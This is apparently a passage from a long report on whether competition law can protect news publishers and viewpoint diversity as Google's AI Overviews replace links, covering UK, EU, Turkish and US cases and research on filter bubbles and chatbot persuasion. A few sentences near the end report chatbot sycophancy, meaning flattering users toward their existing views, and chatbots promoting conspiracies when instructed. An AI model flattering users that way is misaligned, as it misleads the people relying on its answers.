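Google disputes the outside studies. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites had stayed roughly stable over the year, and that the clicks had become more valuable because people who still click tend to stay longer. Reid published no figures. Newspapers could also have lost many visits even if the total was stable, and Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing visits while others, such as forums and video sites, gained them.

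France offers a better test than any of these numbers. Google launched AI Overviews there on July 22, 2026, 16 months later than in several other European countries. Comparing traffic to news sites in France and in neighboring countries, before and after that date, could separate the effect of the summaries from wider trends. Five French publishing groups told the European Commission in October that they had gathered evidence since the launch, but Rijo notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures.

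### The British opt-out

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has written the most detailed rules so far. Under a 2024 law, it can give a company with entrenched power in a digital market "strategic market status" and then regulate its conduct without first proving that the company broke the law. The CMA gave Google this status for general search in October 2025 and imposed its first requirement on June 3, 2026.

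The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to offer a publisher opt-out, which lets any website withhold its content from AI answers while staying in the list of links. The opt-out covers training, in which a model learns from a text, and grounding, in which the system retrieves a page to write a particular answer. Google may not rank publishers lower in the ordinary results for opting out. It also may not get around their choice by acquiring the same pages elsewhere, for instance by paying another company to copy them. Publishers anywhere can opt out, but Google has to honor their choice only in answers that people in the UK see.

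The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until December 3, 2026 to comply, and three more months to offer the choice for single pages. Page-level control would let the city newspaper withhold its month-long rent investigation while leaving its short news items available. Google began testing a switch with British sites on the day of the order and plans to offer it worldwide. Sites that use the switch receive no visits from AI Overviews or AI Mode, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026).

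Publishers had asked for a good deal more, and the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives its reasons for refusing:

- Many wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could block one and admit the other. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the opt-out but cost more, because Google would have to collect much of the web twice.
- Several wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA thought the extra complexity would make it harder for publishers to choose.
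- Many objected that Google could still find withheld articles in open-source datasets. The CMA left this route open because anyone can use such datasets.
- Some wanted the CMA to speed up its work on payment terms. It promised to do so "if needed" after watching how the opt-out affects negotiations.

Google also does not have to remove articles that its models have already learned from.

Two further changes affect readers more than publishers. The CMA first suggested that Google credit every source that makes a "significant contribution" to an answer, but dropped the idea because those sources would be difficult to identify. It also gave up on making Google publish measurements of how accurate its answers are, since Google could lose ground to rivals that did not have to do the same. Google must still take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately. The order lists "source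 diversity" among the things to consider when it does so, along with user experience and "design aesthetics". This is the order's only mention of diversity, and it concerns how Google attributes its sources, not how many points of view the answer contains.

Publishers may not be able to afford to use the opt-out. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, a publisher that stays in supplies material for the summaries that replace visits to its site, while one that leaves gives up the part of the page that users increasingly see first. Each publisher's best choice also depends on what the others do. Suppose five newspapers have reported on the same vote about rent control. If one leaves, Google can write the same answer from the other four. The newspaper that left loses any clicks its citations brought and does not win back the readers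 who stop at the summary. If all five left, Google would have a reason to pay them, but none of them gains by leaving first.

The order does improve the evidence by requiring Google to tell publishers how often their content appears in AI features and how often people click on it, and to label the visits that come from those features. However, Google will combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and a count of the clicks a publisher received can't show how many it would have received without the summary. To calculate the order's benefits, the CMA had to estimate how much of news sites' traffic comes from Google. Google objected that the estimate was too high, but the CMA decided not to investigate further because it thought the benefits it had not counted were probably larger than any error.

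A second British requirement, from June 17, obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI features, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The regulator has done less to help rival search engines. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, objected that the first set of proposals would do little to open up the data or the distribution channels that competitors need. In September the CMA consulted on a rule about users' choice of search engine, and it was still analyzing the responses in late October, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026).

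### The European Commission's cases

The European Commission has to prove more than the CMA does. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and in December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google had done so. The Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* sets out two theories. Under the first, exploitation, Google may have imposed unfair terms on publishers by using their articles without appropriate payment and without letting them refuse unless they gave up search traffic. Under the second, exclusion, Google may have given itself access to content, including YouTube videos, that rival AI developers cannot get on the same terms.

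The European Publishers Council filed its complaint two months later. It wants control over AI use, information about the effect on traffic, and a framework for licensing and payment. It also contends that Google's breaches of copyright law are a sign of abuse. That argument has some support in a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which held that a competition authority examining Meta could take breaches of data protection law into account.

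Google's opt-out could weaken the exploitation theory, at least for the future. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision, with answers due by August 28. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the replies could determine the outcome. If hardly any publishers plan to opt out, Google can say that they value appearing in the answers, and publishers can say that opting out would harm them too much. The number alone will not show who is right, which is presumably why the Commission also asked for reasons.

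The October complaint from the five French groups adds evidence to this investigation. It also broadens the range of complainants, because the groups represent magazines, trade titles, independent news sites and marketing businesses as well as large publishers. The Commission has no deadline for a decision and can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

On August 11 the Alliance de la presse d'information générale, which represents France's general newspapers, instead asked the French competition authority to enforce promises Google made in 2022 about paying for news, as PPC Land's *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic* reports. The association complains that Google launched its AI features before negotiating in good faith and offered only a simple update to existing licenses, according to its statement in CEPIC's *Google's AI services* (2026). Once the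 Commission opens a case, national authorities can no longer apply EU competition rules to the same conduct, which may explain why the association relied on the older promises. In 2024 the authority had already fined Google €250 million for breaking several of them, partly because the company had trained its chatbot on press articles without telling the publishers.

The Digital Markets Act sets fixed rules for the largest platforms, one of which forbids them to rank their own services above similar services from others. In *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found that Google had broken this rule by favoring its shopping, flight, train, hotel, map, translation, sports and gaming services, fined it and ordered it to stop. The finding does not name AI Overviews. The reasoning might extend to them, since a box of football scores above the links to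 sports websites resembles a summary above the links to newspapers. However, the Commission would first have to show that AI Overviews are a service distinct from search, and Google told the CMA that search is one integrated product.

In November 2025, the Commission opened another investigation under the same Act that is closer to publishers' concerns. It examines whether Google gives their websites fair and non-discriminatory access to its search results, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025).

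### Turkey and the United States

Turkey's Competition Board has already done what publishers want from the Commission, though only provisionally. On October 8, 2026, it adopted an interim order while it investigates whether Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode are an abuse of dominance. It announced both steps on November 2. The authority said it strongly suspected discriminatory and exploitative practices toward news publishers, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Google'ın yapay zekâ hizmetlerine soruşturma! Rekabet Kurulundan geçici tedbir kararı* (2026). Google must let news publishers decide on AI use of their content without losing visibility elsewhere in its services, avoid discriminating among them, and offer terms that reflect the economic value of their content. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, notes that the announcement gives no deadline or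 technical method.

The Turkish order goes further than the British one on money because it covers the value of the content as well as the right to withhold it. But it protects only news publishers, whereas any website can use the British opt-out. In the rent control example, the city newspaper would benefit from both orders, but the tenants' union would benefit only from the British one. The investigation also covers whether the features shut out rival chatbots. Brazil's competition authority is looking into AI summaries too, as part of an inquiry, begun in 2019, into Google and the news.

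American law has given publishers less. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, chiefly by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine. His September 2025 remedies aim to create competitors. Google may no longer sign exclusive distribution contracts, including for Gemini, and must share some of its search data with rivals. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, allowed it to keep paying for default placement, and rejected the government's proposal to let publishers opt out of having their content used for AI. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Even if the remedies produce strong rivals, those rivals may not give readers different answers.

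Ten days after the remedies decision, Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews. Its main theory is reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company agrees to trade with another only if it gets something else in return. On Penske's account, Google supplies search traffic only to publishers who also supply articles for its AI answers. Penske said that AI Overviews appeared on about a fifth of the searches that led to its sites, and that its commissions on readers' purchases had fallen by more than a third from their peak. Google called the claims meritless. Penske has to overcome a strong presumption in American law that even a monopolist may choose its trading partners and its terms. The worldwide opt-out may also help Google, although it could not undo losses from earlier years.

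### "Diverse and antagonistic sources"

No authority in any of these cases is asking whether an answer about rent control includes enough points of view. The US Supreme Court came closer to that question in 1945, in *Associated Press v. United States*. The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared news. Its bylaws forbade members to sell that news to outsiders and made it very hard for members' competitors to join. The *Chicago Sun*, a new rival to the *Chicago Tribune*, could not get in. The Court held that the bylaws illegally restrained trade. In the majority opinion, Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment rests on the assumption that the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources".

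Advocates of pluralism like to quote the phrase, but Black used it only to reject the Associated Press's argument that freedom of the press protected it from competition law. The offense was an ordinary one, an agreement among competitors that kept others out. The Court did not hold that a company breaks the law whenever too few views reach the public.

Since the late 1970s, American courts have judged business conduct mainly by its effect on consumers through prices, output and quality. That standard suits Google, because AI Overviews are free and the company can point to billions of users. Harm to suppliers can also count. In 2022 a federal judge stopped Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster because the merger would have reduced advances for likely bestsellers. A publisher that could show Google underpays for articles might build on that ruling. But the judge looked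 at payments to well-paid authors, not at the range of books available to readers.

European law also keeps the two questions apart, leaving member states to review a merger's effect on media pluralism separately. When the Commission opened its case against Google, it said that "a free and democratic society depends on diverse media", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google’s use of content for AI*. European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use* reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said progress in AI could not come at the expense of such principles. Those are reasons to take up the case, but to win it the Commission has to prove unfair terms or harm to rivals.

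Lawyers could try to argue that diversity is part of quality, so an answer with one perspective is a worse product than an answer with four. They would need a measure of diversity that a court would accept and evidence that users are worse off, even though many users want the shortest answer they can get. The British system leaves more room for such an argument. When the CMA weighed the costs and benefits of its order, it counted the value of news to society among the benefits, called the total "potentially very large" and admitted that it could not state it precisely.

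Even if these cases succeeded completely, Google would keep most of its interpretive power. Suppose Google paid the city newspaper a fair price for its rent investigation but reported the findings selectively. The newspaper could withdraw the article in protest, but the answer would then contain nothing from the most careful source on the subject.

### Publisher revenue and pluralism

Critics of the market-power view point out that money for publishers does not automatically produce a wider range of views. A publisher can spend a payment from Google on reporters, dividends or debt. Payments based on audience size or bargaining strength also favor companies that are already large. Australia provides some evidence. A 2021 law used the threat of arbitration to push Google and Facebook to pay for news, and the deals brought Australian media companies well over A$100 million a year. The terms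 were secret, and the biggest groups negotiated from the strongest position. Facebook declined to deal with the public broadcaster SBS or with The Conversation, a nonprofit site where academics explain their research. An article from a site like that may add more to a debate on rent control than another article from a large newspaper group.

Supporters answer that the method of payment is a choice. Under an agreement with the Canadian government, Google pays C$100 million a year to a collective, which distributes the money mostly according to how much journalistic work each outlet's employees do, with caps on the shares for broadcasters. Large newsrooms still receive more, but because of their staff rather than their bargaining power. Counting journalists does not measure diversity either, since a hundred reporters can all work for one owner with one political line. But supporters need to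 claim only that external pluralism requires independent outlets and that outlets with no income close, not that revenue guarantees pluralism.

Another worry about the opt-out is that the best sources will be the most likely to use it. Careful reporting is expensive, so its publishers have the most to protect, whereas a lobby group or propaganda site wants Google to repeat its material as widely as possible. Something similar has already happened with robots.txt, the file websites use to state which crawlers they allow. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found that about 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with about 9% of misinformation sites. Google's opt-out could have the same effect on AI Overviews, and readers might not notice because the answers would still be fluent.

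The CMA replies that the power to leave changes Google's behavior even if few publishers use it. A company that might lose good sources has a reason to pay them, credit them and send them readers, and page-level control lets a publisher make a credible threat without withdrawing everything. This should work for a newspaper with exclusive material, but it is less convincing for the many outlets whose coverage Google can replace with someone else's, because Google would lose almost nothing if any one of them left.

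Those outlets could have real leverage if they acted together, but competition law can hinder this. Newspapers that agreed to withhold their articles from Google until it paid could face a case for restraining trade, and *Associated Press* was a ruling against newspapers that had combined to withhold news. Australia addressed this by allowing publishers to bargain collectively. In the United States, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have given news publishers a similar exemption, failed in successive Congresses.

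## The case that AI answers do not narrow public understanding

Publishers' lost revenue matters to the wider public mainly if readers end up knowing less or hearing fewer views. Defenders of AI answers doubt that this is happening. They point out that few people ever used a results page to compare sources. Researchers spent years looking for evidence that earlier algorithms narrowed what people saw, and they found little. If AI answers lead people to agree more often, that could be an improvement, provided that what they agree on is true.

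### What people did with a list of links

The typical search user never opened three pages on rent control and then looked for a fourth. Bing Pan and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Google's results in an eye-tracking experiment with students, reported in *In Google We Trust* (2007). The students still favored the links at the top, although Google had ranked those pages last.

Many searchers open no website even when no AI answer appears. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* cites research from early 2026 in which 54% of searches ended without a click when no AI Overview appeared, compared with 72% when one did. If the two sets of searches were otherwise alike, the overview prevented a click in 18 of every 100 searches, and another 54 would have ended without one anyway. The people who made those 54 searches probably see more in a written answer than they did before, and Lewandowski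 also accepted that this is possible.

These figures make AI answers look a little better by comparison than they should. Many searches without a click are for a football score or a shop's opening hours, where nobody needed a second view, and people with a political question may have opened more pages than the average suggests. Even a reader who clicked only once could have met more arguments than fit in a short summary, since a long newspaper article on rent control might quote a landlord, two tenants and an economist.

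Direct comparisons disagree, partly because researchers choose different baselines. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Augenstein, 2025) found that the claims made by 27 language models had become more varied over three years, but that every model was still less diverse than a search baseline. That baseline reflects what search offers, which is more than most people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared readers of The Washington Post and found that those who received AI answers took in a wider range of topics.

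### The hunt for the filter bubble

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the American activist Eli Pariser described asking two friends to search for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One saw news about the spill and the other saw investment information. Pariser feared that personalization, which tailors results to what a company knows about each user, would leave everyone in a separate world of information. Germany's constitutional court expressed a similar worry in its 2018 ruling on public broadcasting.

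The research gave Pariser little support. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues reviewed it in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (2016) and found hardly any evidence to justify the worry. Mario Haim, Andreas Graefe and Hans-Bernd Brosius (2018) later tested Google News in Germany with artificial accounts. They gave some accounts explicit subject preferences and had others browse the web in character so that Google could infer their interests. The inferred interests had small effects on the diversity of the articles, and the researchers otherwise found no sign of a bubble. Another experiment with news aggregators, *No Filter Bubbles?*, estimated that personalization changed the diversity of the news by 8–12%.

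In a larger test before Germany's federal election in September 2017, more than 1,500 volunteers installed software that searched Google for the same 16 parties and politicians every four hours. Apart from local results, most volunteers received nearly the same links.

Newspapers also use algorithms to suggest what to read next. *Do not blame it on the algorithm* (Möller, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) simulated the three recommendations that would accompany each of 1,000 articles from the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. It compared several algorithms with the choices of the paper's own editors and with a random draw from 21,973 articles. It measured diversity as the distance between each recommended article and the original on a statistical map of topics. Editors' choices had an average distance of 91.3 and random ones 114.6. An algorithm that matched readers by their whole reading history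 scored 116.0, so its personalized recommendations were more varied in topic than the editors' choices. An algorithm that suggested what other readers of the same article had read scored only 90.0. However, scores varied so much from article to article that the systems' results overlapped heavily.

Natali Helberger, one of the paper's four authors, argued two years later that platforms hold opinion power of their own. That argument is consistent with the paper's findings, because a company can greatly influence public debate without sorting its users into bubbles. However, Möller and colleagues explicitly did not measure the diversity of viewpoints, and every article came from one newspaper. Their result means that readers of a story about housing might also see one about football or Syria, but not necessarily both sides of an argument about rent control.

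Two further studies looked at what people chose to read. Richard Fletcher, Antonis Kalogeropoulos and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analyzed tracking data from British internet users. People who reached news through search engines, social media and aggregators read a wider range of outlets than people who went straight to news sites, although partisan outlets were also more prominent in their reading. Keen news readers may use more routes to the news, so the data cannot prove that search broadened anyone's reading. Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023) were better able to separate the algorithm's effects from users' choices. Around the US elections of 2018 and 2020, participants installed a browser extension that recorded about 328,000 pages of Google results, the links they clicked and the other sites they visited. The sites people chose were more partisan and less reliable than the ones Google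 had shown them.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes concentration on a few popular outlets as a consistent finding about traditional search, regardless of who is searching. In *Search as News Curator* (2019), Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos recorded the news articles in Google's Top Stories box for more than 200 queries over a month in 2017. They found 678 sources, but the top fifth accounted for 86% of appearances, and CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post together accounted for 23%. Efrat Nechushtai and Seth Lewis (2019) asked 168 Americans to report what Google News recommended to them. Liberals and conservatives received very similar recommendations, and five organizations supplied nearly half of the total. Haim and colleagues also found that Google News favored some German outlets and neglected others that had large audiences.

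### From a list to a merged answer

Critics of AI answers mostly fear that people will see the same thing, whereas Pariser feared they would see different things. The audits weaken the critics' case. If Google showed nearly everyone the same links, and a few outlets supplied most of them, then search was already directing a great deal of attention to a small number of newsrooms.

Defenders can reply that AI answers inherited this concentration rather than created it. That is reasonable as far as sources go, but the audits all studied lists, in which rival sources stay visible and separate. When CNN had the top link, a smaller paper with a different account might be in sixth place, and a reader could notice from the headlines alone that the two disagreed. An answer engine merges the accounts, so the disagreement appears in the answer only if the model includes it. Lee and colleagues, discussing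 their own favorable results, warn that a summary that covers more topics may still obscure disagreement or favor one account of events.

Neither side can easily rely on the study by Robertson and colleagues, which is often cited to show that users were more responsible than Google for partisan reading. That conclusion depended on users having a list of results to choose from. With a written answer, the company makes most of the choice, so it deserves more blame for a slanted answer and more credit for a balanced one. A landlord who always clicked on the landlords' association may now read the tenants' argument in the same paragraph. The merged answer is an improvement for that landlord but a loss for a reader who used to compare the two sites.

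The audits also do not show that algorithms in general are harmless. Damian Trilling, who co-wrote the Volkskrant study, says that some recommenders narrow what people see and others broaden it, according to the European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber* (2025). The effect depends on the design, and the Volkskrant study tested each design only once, without letting readers' clicks influence later recommendations. Möller and colleagues expected that in a live system the neglected subjects would appear less and less over time unless somebody deliberately protected them.

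### Agreement as a gain

A third defense became prominent in 2026. It accepts that AI answers make people's information more alike and welcomes it.

The philosopher Dan Williams set out the argument on March 3 in an essay called "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts and editors to ordinary people, with all their biases, and that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, do the reverse. He writes that "LLMs are a technocratising force. They shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). The Ukrainian site Hvylya summarizes his commercial and psychological reasons. AI companies compete to offer the most intelligent and accurate system, whereas social networks compete for attention. A chatbot can also answer a person's particular doubts about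 vaccines at any length, without tiring and without the condescension that makes people resent human experts. Williams claims only an effect "at the margin". He thinks governments would do far more to weaken right-wing populism by bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want.

The journalist Dylan Matthews makes a similar case in *Pro-social media*, which divides communication technologies into diverging ones, such as the printing press and social media, and converging ones, such as American network television. Matthews groups LLMs with television because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context. Matthews gives the example of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot and killed in her car in Minneapolis. X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered no, to an audience that included many of Elon Musk's admirers,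 and other companies' models gave similar replies.

Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, also argues that lawyers, bankers and consultants pay for AI and need it to be right, so everyone else benefits from their demand for accuracy. This is plausible for tax law but less obviously true of rent control, where no paying customer can easily tell that an answer has left out half the argument.

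In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times examined how the main chatbots would influence people with different political and social views. He took those views from tens of thousands of Americans' answers to survey questions about policy and society. He reports that every chatbot drew people away from the extremes. Grok pulled toward the center-right, and ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek toward the center-left. The chatbots also almost never endorsed the conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines that are overrepresented on social media.

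James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that the users in Burn-Murdoch's test were language models, so no real person changed their mind. Burn-Murdoch told half of the models what to believe, then calculated each user's new position by giving 80% weight to the old one and 20% to the chatbot's reply.

Much of the result follows from that formula. Put political views on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). If a chatbot's answers sit at 5, a user at 9 ends up at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2, and a user at 1 ends up at 1.8. The gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. It would shrink by the same amount wherever the chatbot's answers sat, as long as both users got the same reply. Suppose instead that the chatbot flatters the users by moving its answers halfway toward their views, to 7 and 3. The users then end up at 8.6 and 1.4, and the gap still shrinks, to 7.2 points. Under this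 rule, the gap fails to shrink only if the chatbot's answers match the users' views completely or are more extreme.

Rosen-Birch is right that the 20% is an assumption and that much depends on it. He is less fair in saying that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners still got moderating replies, on average, when the chatbots knew their politics. That is useful evidence of what chatbots say to people with different views, but only experiments with human participants can establish whether those people then move a fifth of the way, ignore the reply or become more entrenched. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint by political scientists, predicts little change in either direction, because most people will go on consuming little political news and lasting shifts in opinion are hard to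 produce.

The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) disputes the contrast with social media. It argues that social media exposes people to more viewpoints than a tightly edited newspaper does, and that outlets such as Fox News have done more to polarize people. If so, moving from social feeds to AI answers would expose people to somewhat fewer viewpoints and might reduce polarization less than its supporters hope.

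The argument also depends on AI being better at spreading truth than falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. The chatbot could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who had talked to the version promoting the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. But telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

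The public gains from convergence when the company has chosen to instruct its model to be accurate. Williams and Matthews think companies have good reasons to do this, and the behavior of most current chatbots supports their view. But a company can later withdraw that instruction, which is the pluralism lawyers' objection. The Argument, which broadly shares Matthews's view, also concedes that AI can create a shared reality that isn't true.

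### Values, unsettled science and mistaken experts

Expert consensus is most useful on questions of fact, and rent control is only partly a question of fact. In 2012 the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether rent limits in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing; 81% disagreed and 2% agreed. An answer engine that reports this result tells most voters something they do not know. But Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian (2019) found that rent control in San Francisco made tenants about 20% less likely to move and also led affected landlords to cut the supply of rental housing by 15%. Economists have no special authority on whether the first effect is worth the second, so a retired tenant and a young couple looking for their first apartment can accept both numbers and vote differently.

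Chatbots do take sides on such trade-offs, in a way that expertise could not explain. Six of them backed an existing policy about 70% of the time but supported the same trade-off only about 34% of the time when researchers presented it as new, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). If that holds for rent control, chatbots would tell voters to keep it in a city that already has it and not to adopt it in the next city, on the same evidence.

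On moral questions, moderate views and expert-aligned views have often diverged, though Burn-Murdoch treats them as if they went together. Matthews gives a counterexample from network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American televisions in use at dinnertime showed one of three network newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were riding buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later the same opinion was acceptable on air, because activists and other outlets had kept arguing for a position that the consensus treated as extreme.

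When science is unsettled, official advice can lag behind the evidence. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Aerosol specialists disagreed, and in July 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to take airborne spread seriously, which the organization later did. An answer engine that deferred to official bodies would have stated the wrong answer as fact for months. A results page would also have put the organization's statement at the top, which makes the difference between the two smaller. But the dissenting scientists would have been somewhere on the list, and some readers would have found them.

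Sometimes nearly all the official advice is wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of children at high risk of allergies to keep peanuts from them until the age of three. Researchers later noticed that peanut allergy was rare in Israel, where babies commonly eat a peanut snack. In a 2015 trial of 640 high-risk infants, 17.2% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic at age five, compared with 3.2% of those who ate them. Parents who followed the official advice had probably made the allergy more likely. An AI answer could have handled this well by giving the official advice and adding that the evidence for it was weak. Williams accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that LLMs might reduce the diversity of ideas in society, according to a second article by Hvylya. Less diversity would mainly hurt the people who discover such mistakes, because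 they need somebody to take a minority view seriously before there is proof.

The economist Lionel Page (2026) expects AI to make experts easier to challenge. His example in *Power to the laypeople!* is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 and answered critics by citing his own credentials. A viewer can now ask a chatbot what the trials found. This is compatible with Williams's theory, since expert opinion as a whole can gain influence while any one expert loses it. But the chatbot has to explain the evidence, and a two-sentence summary at the top of a search page seldom has room for that.

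On many questions, such as who deserves a vote for a local office, there is no body of expert opinion for an answer engine to follow, so it depends on whatever pages it can find. Before the 2026 midterms, The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited a single AI-built site run by one man in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75% (Werdmuller, 2026, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*).

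## The case against diversity rules set by the state

When chatbots rely on one man's website for their election answers, an authority enforcing a duty to present diverse views would have to decide whether the site is one-sided and which other sites or opinions would balance it. Opponents of such rules consider this decision more dangerous than the reliance on one site. An answer about rent control, for example, might cover landlords, tenants and the supply of housing but omit socialists who want to abolish private landlords and libertarians who reject any limit on contracts. Somebody must decide whether that answer is diverse enough. If the government decides, it gains influence over every answer at once, which is the kind of opinion power that pluralism law exists to prevent.

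### Balance on the radio, in newspapers and in feeds

The United States tried a balance rule for almost 40 years. From 1949, the fairness doctrine of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, required stations to cover public issues and to reflect opposing views fairly. In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a right-wing preacher's attack on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply, and in 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*. The Court ranked the audience's First Amendment rights above the broadcasters' because frequencies were scarce and the government chose who could use them. It called the danger that stations would avoid controversial subjects "at best speculative".

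Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, later investigated the origins of the complaint. He reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that Democratic operatives had subsidized Cook's book and organized fairness complaints against right-wing programs, hoping small stations would find the programs too expensive to carry. If he was right, people close to the party in power were using a balance rule to try to push the party's critics off the air.

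The FCC eventually concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. Covering abortion, for example, invited complaints, legal fees and questions about a station's license, while ignoring it carried little risk. The commission abolished the doctrine in 1987, and President Reagan vetoed an attempt by Congress to write it into law. The evidence for this effect came largely from broadcasters, who wanted the rule gone. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa (1997) found that news and talk formats spread quickly on AM radio after the repeal, as the FCC's reasoning predicts. But music was moving to FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and much of the new talk was one-sided. British broadcasters have covered controversial subjects every day under a duty of impartiality.

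An answer engine could avoid breaching a diversity rule more easily than a radio station could, because it can decline to answer. Google already shows fewer AI Overviews on politically sensitive topics, and a diversity duty would give it another reason to withhold them. Google's users would then get the old list of links, which some advocates of pluralism would welcome, but a chatbot that declined to discuss rent control would give the reader neither an answer nor links.

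The Supreme Court rejected a similar duty for newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), without mentioning *Red Lion*. A Florida law entitled political candidates to a free and equally prominent reply when a newspaper attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded one from the Miami Herald. The justices set out at length the argument that a few owners now controlled what the public read, but they unanimously struck down the law because the government may not take over the editor's job of choosing what to print.

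The latest case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), concerned social networks. In 2021 Texas and Florida, whose leaders believed that the networks suppressed conservatives, limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that selecting and arranging other people's posts is itself expression, and that a state may not interfere with it to advance its own idea of ideological balance. As Truth on the Market's *What Do the NetChoice Cases Mean for Online Speech?* (2024) explains, the formal result was narrow because the justices only sent both cases back to lower courts that had analyzed them wrongly. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* nevertheless predicts that courts will strike down laws meant to "improve" the marketplace of ideas.

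*Red Lion* does little to support a diversity duty for AI answers, since nobody needs a government license to publish one. Supporters could point to another kind of scarcity, because few companies can afford both an index of the web and a leading language model. But the Court's reasoning depended on the government having to choose among broadcasters, and in 1997 the justices declined to extend it to the internet. *Tornillo* is a closer precedent. A duty to add the tenants' argument would intrude even further than Florida's law, which made the newspaper print somebody else's text but did not make it write one. And if arranging other people's posts is expression, as in *Moody*, composing a text should be too. The German media authorities' finding that AI Overviews are Google's own content would therefore help Google in an American court, although it exposes the company to more regulation in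 Germany.

### Whether an AI answer is anybody's speech

All this assumes that a person or company is speaking. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a choice that a company leaves to an AI system still expresses any person's view.

The first court to face the question of whether a chatbot's words are speech did not decide it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. The judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the words were speech, as Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point. *The Listener’s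 First Amendment* contrasts this with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to a false statement by ChatGPT, as if a publisher had made it. OpenAI won that case and now raises a First Amendment defense in a suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

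In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions to block speech but not its decisions to recommend it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes this distinction. An answer engine both blocks and recommends, since it leaves out most of the pages it finds and puts a few forward.

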